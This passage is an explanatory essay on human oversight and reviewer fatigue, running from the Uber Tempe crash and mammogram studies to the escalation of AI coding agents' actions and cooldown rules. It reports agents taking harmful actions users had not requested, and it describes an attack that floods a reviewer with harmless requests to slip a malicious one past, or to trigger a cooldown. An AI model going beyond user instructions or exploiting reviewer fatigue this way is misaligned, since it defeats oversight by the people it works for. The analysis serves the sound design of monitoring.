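On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the operator had been streaming a television show on her phone for the whole trip and had spent nearly a third of it looking down towards the phone.

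The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as a bicycle and an unknown object, and never predicted her path correctly. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to avoid needless hard braking and to give the operator time to take over. The operator looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time to stop.

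The NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor. The operator had seven hours available for sleep the night before and had been driving for only about 45 minutes that evening. The vigilance decrement is not a good explanation either, because she was streaming the show from the start rather than becoming distracted over the watch.

Investigators attributed her behaviour to automation complacency, which means paying too little attention to an automated system, usually because it seldom fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. On an earlier pass along the road where the crash happened, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

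Complacency is hard to separate from ordinary rule-breaking. Uber prohibited operators from using phones, but supervisors rarely reviewed the in-car camera recordings. Five months before the crash, the company had also removed the second operator from its test cars. A second person could have spotted the pedestrian and would have made it much harder for the operator to watch television. The NTSB blamed the operator's inattention but also faulted Uber for failing to guard against a predictable problem. A better-rested operator might well have done the same under those conditions.

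### Reliable machines and rare dangers

The better an automated system works, the less an operator gains from checking it. Each check takes effort and almost always finds nothing wrong. The research the NTSB reviewed shows that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail.

An operator's own experience can make this worse, because it includes too few failures to judge from. If a car makes a serious error on 4% of its trips, an operator who supervises 73 trips still has a 5% chance of seeing none. An error that occurs on one trip in a thousand would probably not appear in that sample, but a company that runs 50,000 trips should expect about 50.

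When dangers are rare, people are also more likely to miss them even when they are looking. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it closely in searches of X-rayed luggage. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which people found a smaller share of the targets when about 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, people also raised fewer false alarms and decided more quickly that an image was safe.

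Recordings of eye movements show that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and take longer to look at the target. They are also less likely to recognise the target once they have looked straight at it.

Much of this effect comes from a change in the response criterion, which is how much evidence a screener requires before stopping a bag. Suppose 20 bags in every 1,000 contain a weapon, and a screener who treats both kinds of error alike gets 84% of the dangerous bags and 84% of the safe ones right. The screener misses three weapons and stops about 156 safe bags. If the same screener requires more evidence but is no better or worse at telling the bags apart, they might miss 10 weapons and stop 22 safe bags. The change is tempting because total mistakes fall from 159 to 32, but the number of missed weapons triples.

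| Screener's criterion | Weapons missed | Safe bags stopped | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3 | 156 | 159 |
| Stricter | 10 | 22 | 32 |

Unlike the vigilance decrement, the low-prevalence effect does not depend on how long someone has been working. It can affect a fresh reviewer from the first prompt, so rest alone would not remove it.

Airports reduce the problem by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images. Donnelly and colleagues mention one study of working screeners in which 4% of the images contained a fake. Screeners also look for ordinary prohibited items, so they find something more often than they would if they looked only for bombs. A company could plant dangerous commands among a programmer's prompts, though Anthropic's test did this only to measure how many of the commands people caught.

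A good filter can make dangerous actions either rarer or more common among the prompts a programmer sees. If a classifier removes the most obviously dangerous commands and passes on the rest, danger becomes rarer. Claude Code's automatic mode makes it more common, because many of its prompts concern actions it has blocked. The low-prevalence research suggests that people will look more carefully at such prompts, but they will never see a dangerous action that the classifier wrongly labels safe.

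### The radiologists who got faster

The strongest evidence against a general vigilance decrement comes from breast cancer screening. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the mammograms of more than a million women from 46 screening centres in England, read by 360 radiologists and other qualified specialists. The computer recorded the time of each decision, and the team counted any gap of 20 minutes or more as a break. They also tracked cancers that appeared within three years of screening, to count those the readers had missed.

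Readers found cancer at about the same rate throughout a session covering up to 200 women, which took most readers over two hours. As the session went on, they became faster and recalled fewer women for further tests.

| Woman's place since the last break | Share recalled | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.66% | 74 s |
| 100th | 3.69% | 61 s |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55 s |

Most women whom readers recall do not have cancer, so the fall in recalls spared many women needless anxiety and tests. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest recall rates in the table would be 28,400 recalls. The recall rate rose again after a break.

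The data came from a trial in which two readers worked through the same mammograms in opposite orders for about half the women. Both readers recalled fewer women for further tests as they went on, so the trend cannot have come from easier cases at the end. The trend also appeared at every session length, so it did not come from a mixture of fast readers with long sessions and slow readers with short ones.

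The readers' sensitivity did not improve. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the readers adopted a stricter criterion and stopped searching sooner, much as people do when targets are rare. The women they no longer recalled were mostly healthy, with minimal signs of cancer, so the stricter criterion did more good than harm in this case.

A finding of "no significant decrement" does not rule out a small one. For every five additional women, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 100 women, this compounds to about 4% lower odds, with an interval from 11% lower to 2% higher. An earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women found that detected cancers fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases and false alarms fell by 19%. The two results are statistically compatible, although Taylor-Phillips and colleagues contrast them. Both effects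 are far smaller than the collapse in attention that Waymo saw in its test drivers.

Other field studies are few and much smaller. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four field studies, including the Norwegian one, among 608 publications on the vigilance decrement. Of the other three, the wartime report on radar operators found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes, but a later study of 16 radar operators found none. In the third, at an international airport, screeners who could work for up to an hour and take a break when they wanted detected as many fake weapons as those who worked for 20 minutes. Rules based on the assumption that everyone's performance declines after half an hour are therefore supported mostly by laboratory work.

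### Would programmers and remote assistants do as well?

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest several reasons why the readers' performance did not decline. They could take as long as they needed over each image and choose when to rest. Any signs of cancer stayed on the screen until the readers had decided. The readers also cared about the outcome, unlike volunteers watching a laboratory clock, who lose nothing if they miss a jump.

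A programmer who reviews an agent's actions shares two of these advantages. A permission prompt stays on the screen, and the programmer can read it slowly or stop work. Yet these advantages were not enough to keep people attentive in Anthropic's test, where they caught far fewer of the planted commands late in a session than early on.

Motivation could account for some of the difference, since the testers had none of their own code at risk. Expertise could too, because each mammogram reader must examine at least 5,000 women's images a year. Judging those images is the reader's whole task, whereas a prompt interrupts a programmer who is trying to get something else done, and clicking "approve" is the quickest way back to it. The approval rate does not explain the difference, since mammogram readers cleared about 96% of women and Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts.

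Like the mammogram readers, remote assistants judge one case after another, and each case needs an answer. But they do not control when the questions arrive, a car may be blocking traffic while it waits, and Waymo assesses them on handling time. In the airport study, the performance of the 22 screeners declined little at low and moderate workloads, but more clearly when bags came quickly. This suggests that assistants' performance might hold steady on an ordinary day and decline during a surge like the San Francisco power outage.

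The mammogram readers always had another image to examine, so their results are of little use for predicting how quiet periods affect an assistant who waits half an hour for a question. That wait is closer to the Level 3 ride in Stuttgart. The results are even less useful for staff who monitor moving vehicles, where a danger may be visible for only a few seconds.

Employers also cannot rely on motivation alone to keep operators alert. Attention lapsed even among people with strong reasons to watch closely: the wartime airmen were hunting submarines that sank Allied ships, and the operator in Tempe was sitting in a car travelling at 45 miles an hour.

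## Whether there is a best amount of human review

If too many requests wear operators out and too few let their attention drift, the best amount of human review ought to lie somewhere in between. People often draw this idea as an inverted U, but they use the same curve for two different claims. The first is that an operator performs best at a moderate load. The second is that the whole system lets the fewest dangers through at a moderate escalation rate, when it passes some but not all of its decisions to a person.

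The claim about the system can be true even if a light load does operators no harm. Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous. If it asks a reviewer about the 20 that look riskiest, these include eight of the dangerous actions, and the reviewer catches all eight. If it asks about the 200 that look riskiest, these include all ten, but the reviewer now catches only half of them, so five are stopped. This reviewer performs best with very little to do, but the system's best escalation rate is still above zero because the reviewer can't stop actions they never see.

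If a light load harms operators, their employer should find them more to do on quiet shifts. If it doesn't, the employer only needs to stop sending requests that aren't worth the operators' attention.

### What Yerkes and Dodson measured

People often cite the Yerkes-Dodson law to support the claim about the operator. In its popular form, the law is that people perform best at a moderate level of arousal or stress. It comes from an experiment in which Yerkes and Dodson (1908), in *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, trained 40 mice to enter a white box instead of a black one. A mouse got an electric shock if it tried the black box. Each mouse had ten trials every morning until it had made no mistakes for three days, and the researchers counted how many trials it needed to learn the habit.

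They varied the strength of the shock. They also made the task easier or harder by changing how much the two boxes differed in brightness.

| Task | Shock strengths tried | Mice at each strength | Strength at which mice learned fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 4 | 420 units, the strongest |
| Medium | 3 | 4 | about 300 units, the middle one |
| Hard | 4 | 2 | 195 units |

The mice learned fastest at a middle strength of shock only on the medium and hard tasks. On the easy task, they generally learned faster as the shocks grew stronger, and Yerkes and Dodson stopped at 420 units to avoid injuring the animals. They concluded that the best strength of shock depends on the task's difficulty.

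Each point on their curves is based on two or four mice, and the curves show how fast an animal learns under punishment, not how accurately a trained worker performs. Shock strength is also a poor proxy for workload, because a weak shock gave the mice little reason to avoid a mistake, whereas an operator on a quiet shift has little to do.

Researchers in the first half of the twentieth century still reported the part about difficulty correctly, but later psychologists dropped it. Harlow, for example, noted that intense punishment could speed up simple avoidance learning in monkeys but kept them from solving moderately complex problems. In the 1950s Hebb drew the relationship between arousal and performance as a single inverted U, which *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* calls incomplete. According to *A review of music performance anxiety in the lens of stress models*,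 Hebb's version was then the accepted one for about fifty years.

*From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U* (Hancock and Ganey, 2003) describes the original paper as "more cited than read" and only loosely related to how people perform under stress. *From law to folklore* (Corbett, 2015) finds no empirical basis for applying the law to stress at work. Corbett suggests that the graph's simplicity helped the law spread, and warns that managers still use the law to justify keeping employees under stress.

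A light load may still do harm. The Stuttgart experiment with sleepy passengers and the simulator studies of passive fatigue are better evidence of this than the Yerkes-Dodson law, because they gave people too little to do. But an employer cannot use the law to justify adding work in search of a supposed peak in performance.

### Operators with several drones

Research on people who supervise several drones or robots addresses the question more directly. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) reviews this work and concludes that performance can suffer at both very low and very high workload. Operators with too little to do fall "out of the loop", becoming observers who are much less able to correct a failure. Those with too much to do cannot take in all the available information and lose track of the situation. Frequent switching between tasks also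 makes their responses slower and less accurate.

These are two separate problems, so performance need not follow a smooth curve with one peak as workload increases. An operator could perform equally well across a wide range of loads and badly only at the extremes.

Some of the best-known work in this field uses computer models. Donmez and colleagues simulated one operator supervising several different unmanned vehicles. In the model, tasks from the vehicles and from the outside world join a queue, and the operator handles them one at a time. A more autonomous vehicle sends tasks less often. The operator's workload affects how efficiently they direct their attention, which changes how long each task takes.

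An employer can use such a model to estimate what would happen to a mission if workload affected attention in a certain way, but not to test whether it does, because the modeller assumes the relationship at the start. Hussein and Abbass also describe a model by Clare that combines operators' trust in the automation with a table that converts workload into performance. The model predicted performance in simulated search and rescue to within 2.3%. That is impressive, but a model with several parts can predict the overall result well even if one part is wrong.

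In another model, by Rusnock and colleagues, the predicted workload closely matched operators' own ratings on a standard questionnaire. This supports the way the model counts load, but it isn't evidence about whether performance falls when load is low.

The most direct support so far for a best workload is Bogg and Birrell's experiment, in which people understood the situation best with five cars. But with three cars the problem was that people micromanaged, which is different from failing to notice danger. The 30% to 70% range that Cummings and colleagues preferred for dispatchers is weaker support, because their simulation calculated how busy dispatchers would be and did not measure how well they worked. Employers have good reason to avoid both extremes, but these studies do not identify a best load for other jobs.

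### How asking less can catch more

The argument about the system assumes that a reviewer has limited attention. Every request uses some of it, even a request about a harmless action, and the reviewer misses more as it runs down. The system's settings determine how many requests it sends, and so partly determine how well the reviewer performs. A system that sends fewer requests about harmless actions may therefore stop more dangerous actions.

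The most doubtful premise is that reviewers miss more as requests accumulate. The mammogram readers in England found cancer at about the same rate over as many as 200 cases. For reviewers like them, more review would catch more errors, and the only reasons to limit it would be cost and delay.

The argument also needs a condition that is easy to overlook, which is that the system must be good at choosing what to ask about. If dangerous requests are spread evenly through the session,

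dangerous actions caught = share of requests that are dangerous × sum of the reviewer's chances of catching each one

An extra request always adds to the sum, because even a tired reviewer has some chance of catching a danger. The total can fall only if the extra requests are so much safer than the earlier ones that the share of dangerous requests drops faster than the sum grows. If the system chose requests at random, that share would stay constant, and the reviewer would always catch more by reviewing more.

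Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, gives a formula for a tiring reviewer that makes it possible to put numbers on this. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

Load is the number of requests the reviewer has handled, and C is their capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every danger in the first 25 requests. Their catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

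Suppose an agent takes 500 actions, ten of them dangerous, and this reviewer checks some of the 500. The table's second column lists assumptions about how well the system picks out risky actions. The last column shows what would happen if the system picked at random.

| Requests | Dangerous actions among them | Reviewer's average chance of catching one | Dangers caught | Dangers caught if chosen at random |
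|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 100% | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 8 | 87% | 7.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 9 | 56% | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 10 | 27% | 2.7 | 2.7 |

A reviewer catches the largest number of risky actions by checking 50 of the 500 if the system selects them well, but by checking all 500 if it selects them at random. So a company that cannot yet tell risky actions from safe ones has little to gain from cutting review requests, however tired its reviewers are.

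Real reviewers may catch far fewer dangers than the reviewer in the table. If that reviewer did only as well as Anthropic's paid testers, who caught 17% of dangers in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, they would stop about 1.4 of the ten dangers when given 50 requests and 0.6 when given 500. Sending fewer requests would still be better, but most of the dangers would get through either way.

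### Turan's simulation

Turan applied the same reviewer formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take. He chose mostly hard cases, including disguised commands to delete files and harmless commands that look alarming. He labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups, 83 actions, as dangerous. A language model scored each action for risk from 0 to 100. The system sent actions above a threshold to the simulated reviewer and let the rest run, so lowering the threshold raised the escalation rate.

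| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger getting through at that rate | Danger getting through at full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, a system that sent about 64% of actions for human review let through about 35 of the 83 dangerous ones, while a system that sent every action for review let through about 47.

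The peak comes entirely from the fatigue Turan assumed. Before adding fatigue, he looked for the threshold with the lowest total penalty, given a reviewer who never made mistakes. He set the penalty for letting a catastrophic action run at 50 times the penalty for a needless request, and the best threshold escalated almost everything. The simulation involved no human reviewers, and Turan acknowledges that the inverted U follows from the shape he chose for the fatigue curve. He presents the result as a reason to run a study on people.

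Other choices affect the numbers too. Two-thirds of the listed actions were dangerous, far more than a programmer would meet in ordinary work. Turan labeled the actions himself, and people could reasonably dispute his labels. When he had a language model label the list in the role of three different reviewers, a pragmatic one judged 87 actions safe and a cautious one judged 45 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

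The results also depend on the order of the requests. In Turan's model, asking the reviewer about an action never makes the outcome worse for that action, because even a tired reviewer has a 20% chance of catching a danger that would otherwise run unchecked. The harm falls on later actions, because each request makes the reviewer more tired. If the reviewer could take the riskiest requests first, adding safer ones at the end would do no harm. A security team can often sort its queue this way, but a programmer usually can't, because the agent waits for each answer before it decides what to do next.

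Someone hostile could also raise a reviewer's load on purpose, so designers should not assume that all of the load comes from ordinary work.

### A system that learns when to stop asking

Turan's system uses one fixed threshold all day. A more flexible system could send more cases for review while the reviewer is fresh and fewer later. Machine learning researchers call the general approach "learning to defer". They train a system to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a human expert, but they usually assume the expert is equally accurate all day.

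Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop that assumption. Their system, FALCON, sorts images into categories with the help of a simulated expert whose accuracy depends on *n*, the number of cases the expert has handled so far. Accuracy first rises as the expert warms up, then declines along an S-shaped curve:

warm-up: accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (*n* ÷ *n*₁)²

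decline: accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *n*₂)))

Here *n*₁ is the number of cases at which the expert's accuracy peaks, *n*₂ is the midpoint of the decline and *k* sets how steep the decline is. One example expert starts at 90% accuracy. In a session of 100 cases, this expert would reach 100% after five cases, fall to 85% after about 38 and to 73% after 60, and end close to a floor of 70%.

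Because of the warm-up, an expert who has handled only a few cases performs slightly below their peak. This is a weak form of the claim that operators need some work to do their best, though the cause is lack of practice rather than boredom.

FALCON uses each image and the expert's case count to decide whether the expert or the AI should classify the image. It learns by trial and error, with a reward for each correct answer. The user sets a lower and an upper limit on the expert's share of the cases, and during training a penalty grows whenever the share goes outside them. Limits of 55% and 65%, for example, leave about 40% of the cases to the AI. Within these limits, FALCON learns which cases to send to the expert and when, but it does not choose the overall escalation rate.

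Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four collections of images and compared it with four earlier methods. Each score is roughly the percentage of correct answers, averaged over every division of the work from all human to all AI.

| Images | FALCON | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Colon tissue (Chaoyang) | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Photographs sorted by emotion (Flickr10K) | 64.4 | 63.3 |
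| Collagen fibres under a microscope (MiceBone) | 86.1 | 84.6 |

FALCON's advantage was larger when the expert tired more. On the everyday objects, with each method trained for the particular pattern of fatigue, FALCON led by 0.8 points when the expert's accuracy stayed above 80%. It led by 3.8 points with normal fatigue and by 5.0 points when the expert's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases.

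When the expert hardly tired, dividing the work between expert and AI was no better than leaving it all to one of them. When the expert did tire, dividing the work was better than leaving it all to either one, so the best escalation rate again lay in the middle. Part of the reason differs from the one in Turan's model. Working alone, the AI classified 65% of the everyday objects correctly, while the simulated experts' accuracy eventually fell to between 40% and 50%, so past a certain point asking the expert was worse than not asking, even for the case at hand.

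The fatigue is simulated, as in Turan's study, and neither model lets the reviewer recover during a session. FALCON's experts also tire by the same amount whether a case is easy or hard. In one test, Zhang and colleagues used a curve from a 1997 study of real mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and FALCON still outperformed the other methods. But the far larger English study found almost no decline over a similar number of cases. If those readers are more typical of experts, FALCON's advantage in practice would be closer to 0.8 points than to 5.0.

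### Alert fatigue in security centres

Analysts in security operations centres check alerts from software that monitors an organisation's computers and networks for attacks, and for years they have had too many to deal with. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications on how AI might reduce the number of alerts that reach analysts.

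Their definition of alert fatigue uses three measures: the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label as malicious, and the drop in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift. A centre has alert fatigue if any of these exceeds a limit the centre has set. By this definition, a centre that receives more alerts than its staff can open can have alert fatigue even if none of its analysts are tired.

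Most alerts are false. In one large centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts came from real attacks. Even a very good filter would leave analysts with mostly harmless alerts. Suppose a filter passes on 99% of the real attacks and only 1% of the harmless alerts. From a million alerts, including 100 real ones, it would pass on 99 real ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Analysts would have a hundredth of the work, but they would still open about 100 harmless alerts for each real attack, and people tend to miss rare targets in this kind of task.

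Analysts cope by suppressing categories of alerts, skimming the queue by severity or relying on the scores their tools assign. These habits save time but leave gaps that a skilled attacker can exploit. In effect, they also lower the escalation rate, with less thought than a designer might have given it.

The evidence that analysts' decisions get worse under this load is weaker. Ndichu and colleagues cite a study in which analysts described such a decline, along with reports from practitioners, but these are impressions, not measurements. Only a small part of the research they reviewed tested a method with analysts at work. There is clear evidence that overloaded people stop looking at some alerts, but not yet of how fast their accuracy falls on the alerts they do look at, a curve that Turan and Zhang and colleagues had to assume.

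### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the agent's permission prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Later in 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. The difference could mean reviewers became more careless, the agent proposed fewer bad actions, or the company counted differently.

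A high approval rate is not enough to prove fatigue. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex can act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but needs approval for anything outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed approval. The reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to proceed after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

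The automatic reviewer approved 99% of requests, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users, although software doesn't get tired. In tests, it also rejected about 90% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. The approval rates are not strictly comparable because the two companies' products differ.

In the sample, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times with manual approval but did so three times with the automatic reviewer, which lowers the escalation rate from 7.2% to 0.03%. These figures do not test the claim that asking less is safer, because OpenAI replaced human review with automatic review instead of dropping review.

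Anthropic's comparison of real sessions has the same problem. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may also have been doing different kinds of work. The harm ratings also came from an AI model.

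### Users who turn the questions off

Too many approval requests can weaken oversight even when people are not tired, because users can turn the requests off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, nearly half of its active command-line users had created a rule that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking, and almost all of these rules permitted practically any command. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of staff had allowed every command that began with "python".

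The reviewers in Turan's and Zhang's models cannot turn off the requests, so a system that asks about every action still gets an answer each time, though from a tired reviewer. In practice, the user may get frustrated and switch to a setting where the system asks about nothing. Its actual escalation rate could then fall below that of a system that asks only about the riskiest actions. Of all the arguments for a moderate escalation rate, this one has the best support from everyday use, and it does not depend on any assumption about fatigue.

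Fewer approvals do not always mean less oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with 750 sessions approve everything automatically in over 40% of sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

The reasons for the interruptions are less reassuring. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing a dangerous action was not among the most common reasons. A user who pays enough attention to correct the code may still miss a command that exposes a password.

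### Telling careless approval from safe requests

A reviewer who reads every request and rejects the 3% that are bad has the same 97% approval rate as one who rejects 3% at random without reading any. If an employer plants 100 plainly dangerous requests over several months, the careful reviewer should reject nearly all of them and the careless one about three. The planted requests have to be rare, because a reviewer who sees one every few minutes will look more attentive than they usually are.

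An employer can also give fresh reviewers a random sample of approved requests and plenty of time to review them. If they would have blocked hardly any, the requests were mostly safe. This check uses real requests instead of invented ones, but it needs a large sample when dangerous requests are rare, and the reviewers may disagree with each other about what counts as dangerous.

Researchers could test whether approval becomes more careless over time by presenting the same requests in different orders, as the mammogram trial did with its images. If people approve a request more readily at the end of a session than at the beginning, the request itself cannot explain the difference. The time spent on each request is another hint, since nobody can read a long command in half a second, though an expert may recognise a familiar one almost at once.

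Anthropic's study with planted commands is the best evidence of this kind so far. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall in the catch rate over a session comes from comparing different people at different points, not from following the same people as they tired. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

In the same study, the classifier let 116 of the planted commands through, and the testers had caught six of those, or about 5%. This suggests that asking people to check everything a good classifier allows would add a lot of work and stop few extra dangers.

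A more careful person might stop many more unwanted actions. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true figure could be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic acknowledges that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to systems that customers rely on. The best escalation rate therefore depends on who the reviewer is, how much damage an action could do and what else would check it.

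Researchers could test the claim about the system directly by randomly assigning programmers to different escalation rates and planting the same dangerous actions in everyone's work, including among the actions the system doesn't escalate. They would then count how many of the planted actions got through in total. If the fewest got through at a moderate rate, the claim would no longer depend on an assumed fatigue curve.

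## What a cooldown is and where the work goes meanwhile

A cooldown holds back most or all requests to an operator for a while after a spell of work. It changes the timing of requests, whereas a lower escalation rate reduces their number over a whole session. The operator may recover during the cooldown, but the machines still encounter situations they can't handle alone. Whether the cooldown makes the whole system safer depends largely on what handles those situations.

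### The five parts of a cooldown

A cooldown rule has five parts. The settings in the table are hypothetical.

| Part | What it settles | Remote assistant | Code reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | When the cooldown starts | The assistant has been busy for over 80% of the last half-hour | The reviewer has answered 50 prompts since the last pause |
| Length | When it ends | After 10 minutes | After 15 minutes |
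| Requests held back | What the operator does not receive | Routine questions from cars | All ordinary prompts |
| Exceptions | What reaches the operator anyway | A collision, if no colleague is free | A block on urgent repairs to a live website |
| Fallback | What handles the requests held back | Another assistant | The agent waits |

If an employer doesn't specify part of a cooldown, a default applies. Without a chosen fallback, requests usually wait in a queue, and emergencies wait with them unless the employer has listed them as exceptions.

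Most research on cooldowns uses other names for them. *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (Savla and Frazzoli, 2009) describes "task release control", in which a controller switches the flow of tasks from a queue to the operator on and off. While the flow is off, tasks wait in the queue, and the controller never discards any. In *Scheduling a Human Channel* (2018), the operator has to rest or "idle" once utilisation reaches a ceiling. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists rotation as a way to prevent fatigue in people who oversee AI agents. Rotation moves people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. These works propose rules or analyse them mathematically, but do not test whether a cooldown helps real operators.

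### Breaks, caps, filters and handovers

Several common measures resemble a cooldown, and an employer may well use them together.

| Measure | How it differs from a cooldown |
|---|---|
| Rest break | It frees the operator from all duties, including watching |
| Shift limit | It restricts total hours, however closely spaced the work is |
| Cap on alerts | It restricts the number of requests per hour but guarantees no pause |
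| Filtering out false alarms | It removes requests that are probably harmless, however fresh or tired the operator is |
| Dropping tasks | Nobody ever handles the request |
| Handing control to automation | Software takes over the work, whether or not the operator needs to recover |

A cap of 12 requests an hour, for example, still allows one every five minutes all day.

Filtering can remove far more work than any cooldown. In *AlertGuardian*, Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied an internet company where more than 70% of the computer systems sent at least 200 alerts a minute on average. Many of these alerts came from oversensitive settings or scheduled restarts. A filter cut the alerts by 93.8% to 95.5%. But out of 200 alerts a minute, it would still pass on about ten, however tired the engineer was.

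Dropping tasks can be the best policy when time is short. In an example from *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010), an operator has 30 seconds for ten tasks, and the chance of a right decision after *t* seconds is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(5 − *t*)). With three seconds for each task, the operator would get about 1.2 of the ten right. The best policy is to drop six tasks and spend 7.5 seconds on each of the other four, which gives about 3.7 right decisions. This makes sense if an unanswered task does no more harm than a wrong answer, but it would be a poor policy if each unanswered task left a car blocking a junction.

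Operators also drop tasks on their own initiative. *Optimal Remote Estimation Over Use-Dependent Packet-Drop Channels* (Ward and Martins, 2016) models a person who manages several drones and must log a target's position whenever it leaves a marked region of the video. The more requests the person has recently received, the more likely they are to ignore the next one. Such an operator is taking an unofficial cooldown without exceptions or a fallback.

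Adaptive automation hands work to software in response to the operator's workload. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) explains that the purpose is to keep demand within a manageable range. Researchers have used brain activity or heart rate to decide when to move the work. A cooldown can use the same software as its fallback, but the operator gets the work back afterwards. Claude Code's automatic mode is a more lasting handover because the classifier checks actions from the start of a session, when the programmer is still fresh.

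### Fixed, count-based and load-based cooldowns

A fixed cooldown starts after a set time on duty. May Mobility requires its remote staff to take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes they work. The rule is easy to plan around and hard to evade, but staff get the same ten minutes after a quiet period as after a difficult one.

Count-based and load-based cooldowns are workload-aware, because they depend on what the operator has recently done. A count-based rule starts after a certain number of requests. Ward and Martins measure workload by count, as the average number of requests over the last few time steps. When the operator has been busy, their system can enlarge the marked region instead of stopping requests altogether. The target then leaves the region less often, but its position is known less precisely.

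A load-based rule takes effect when utilisation gets too high. Zoox monitors the utilisation of its remote staff in real time. According to its letter to Senator Markey, the company responds to high demand by making fewer robotaxis available, bringing in more staff or transferring work to another centre. These steps have a similar trigger to a load-based cooldown, but they are an alternative to it because they reduce the load on everyone instead of resting one person.

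The following table shows three hypothetical rules applied to the same 75 minutes of duty. The fixed rule triggers a cooldown every 75 minutes, the count-based rule after 50 requests, and the load-based rule when the operator has been busy more than half the time.

| What the operator did | Fixed | Count-based | Load-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered 60 cabin checks of 10 seconds each | Yes | Yes | No |
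| Dealt with one collision for 45 minutes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Waited without a request | Yes | No | No |

The count-based rule misses the collision, which is probably the most tiring of the three. The load-based rule catches it but would treat 45 minutes of easy paperwork the same way. It may also miss the effort of switching between 60 different cars.

A count-based rule is also easy to exploit. Turan simulated an attacker who wears out the reviewer with harmless actions and hides one malicious action among them. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. When it escalated 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100. The simulated reviewer had no cooldown, but if it had one, an attacker who knew the rule could send enough harmless requests to trigger it, then slip the malicious action past the fallback.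 The fallback should therefore be at least as strict as the reviewer about unfamiliar actions.

### Why load-based rules need two thresholds

Under the simplest load-based rule, the system sends requests while utilisation is below a single threshold and stops while it is above. Savla and Frazzoli proved that such a rule lets their model operator keep up with the highest possible rate of tasks. But in their model the operator can return to work with no penalty, even after a pause of a few seconds.

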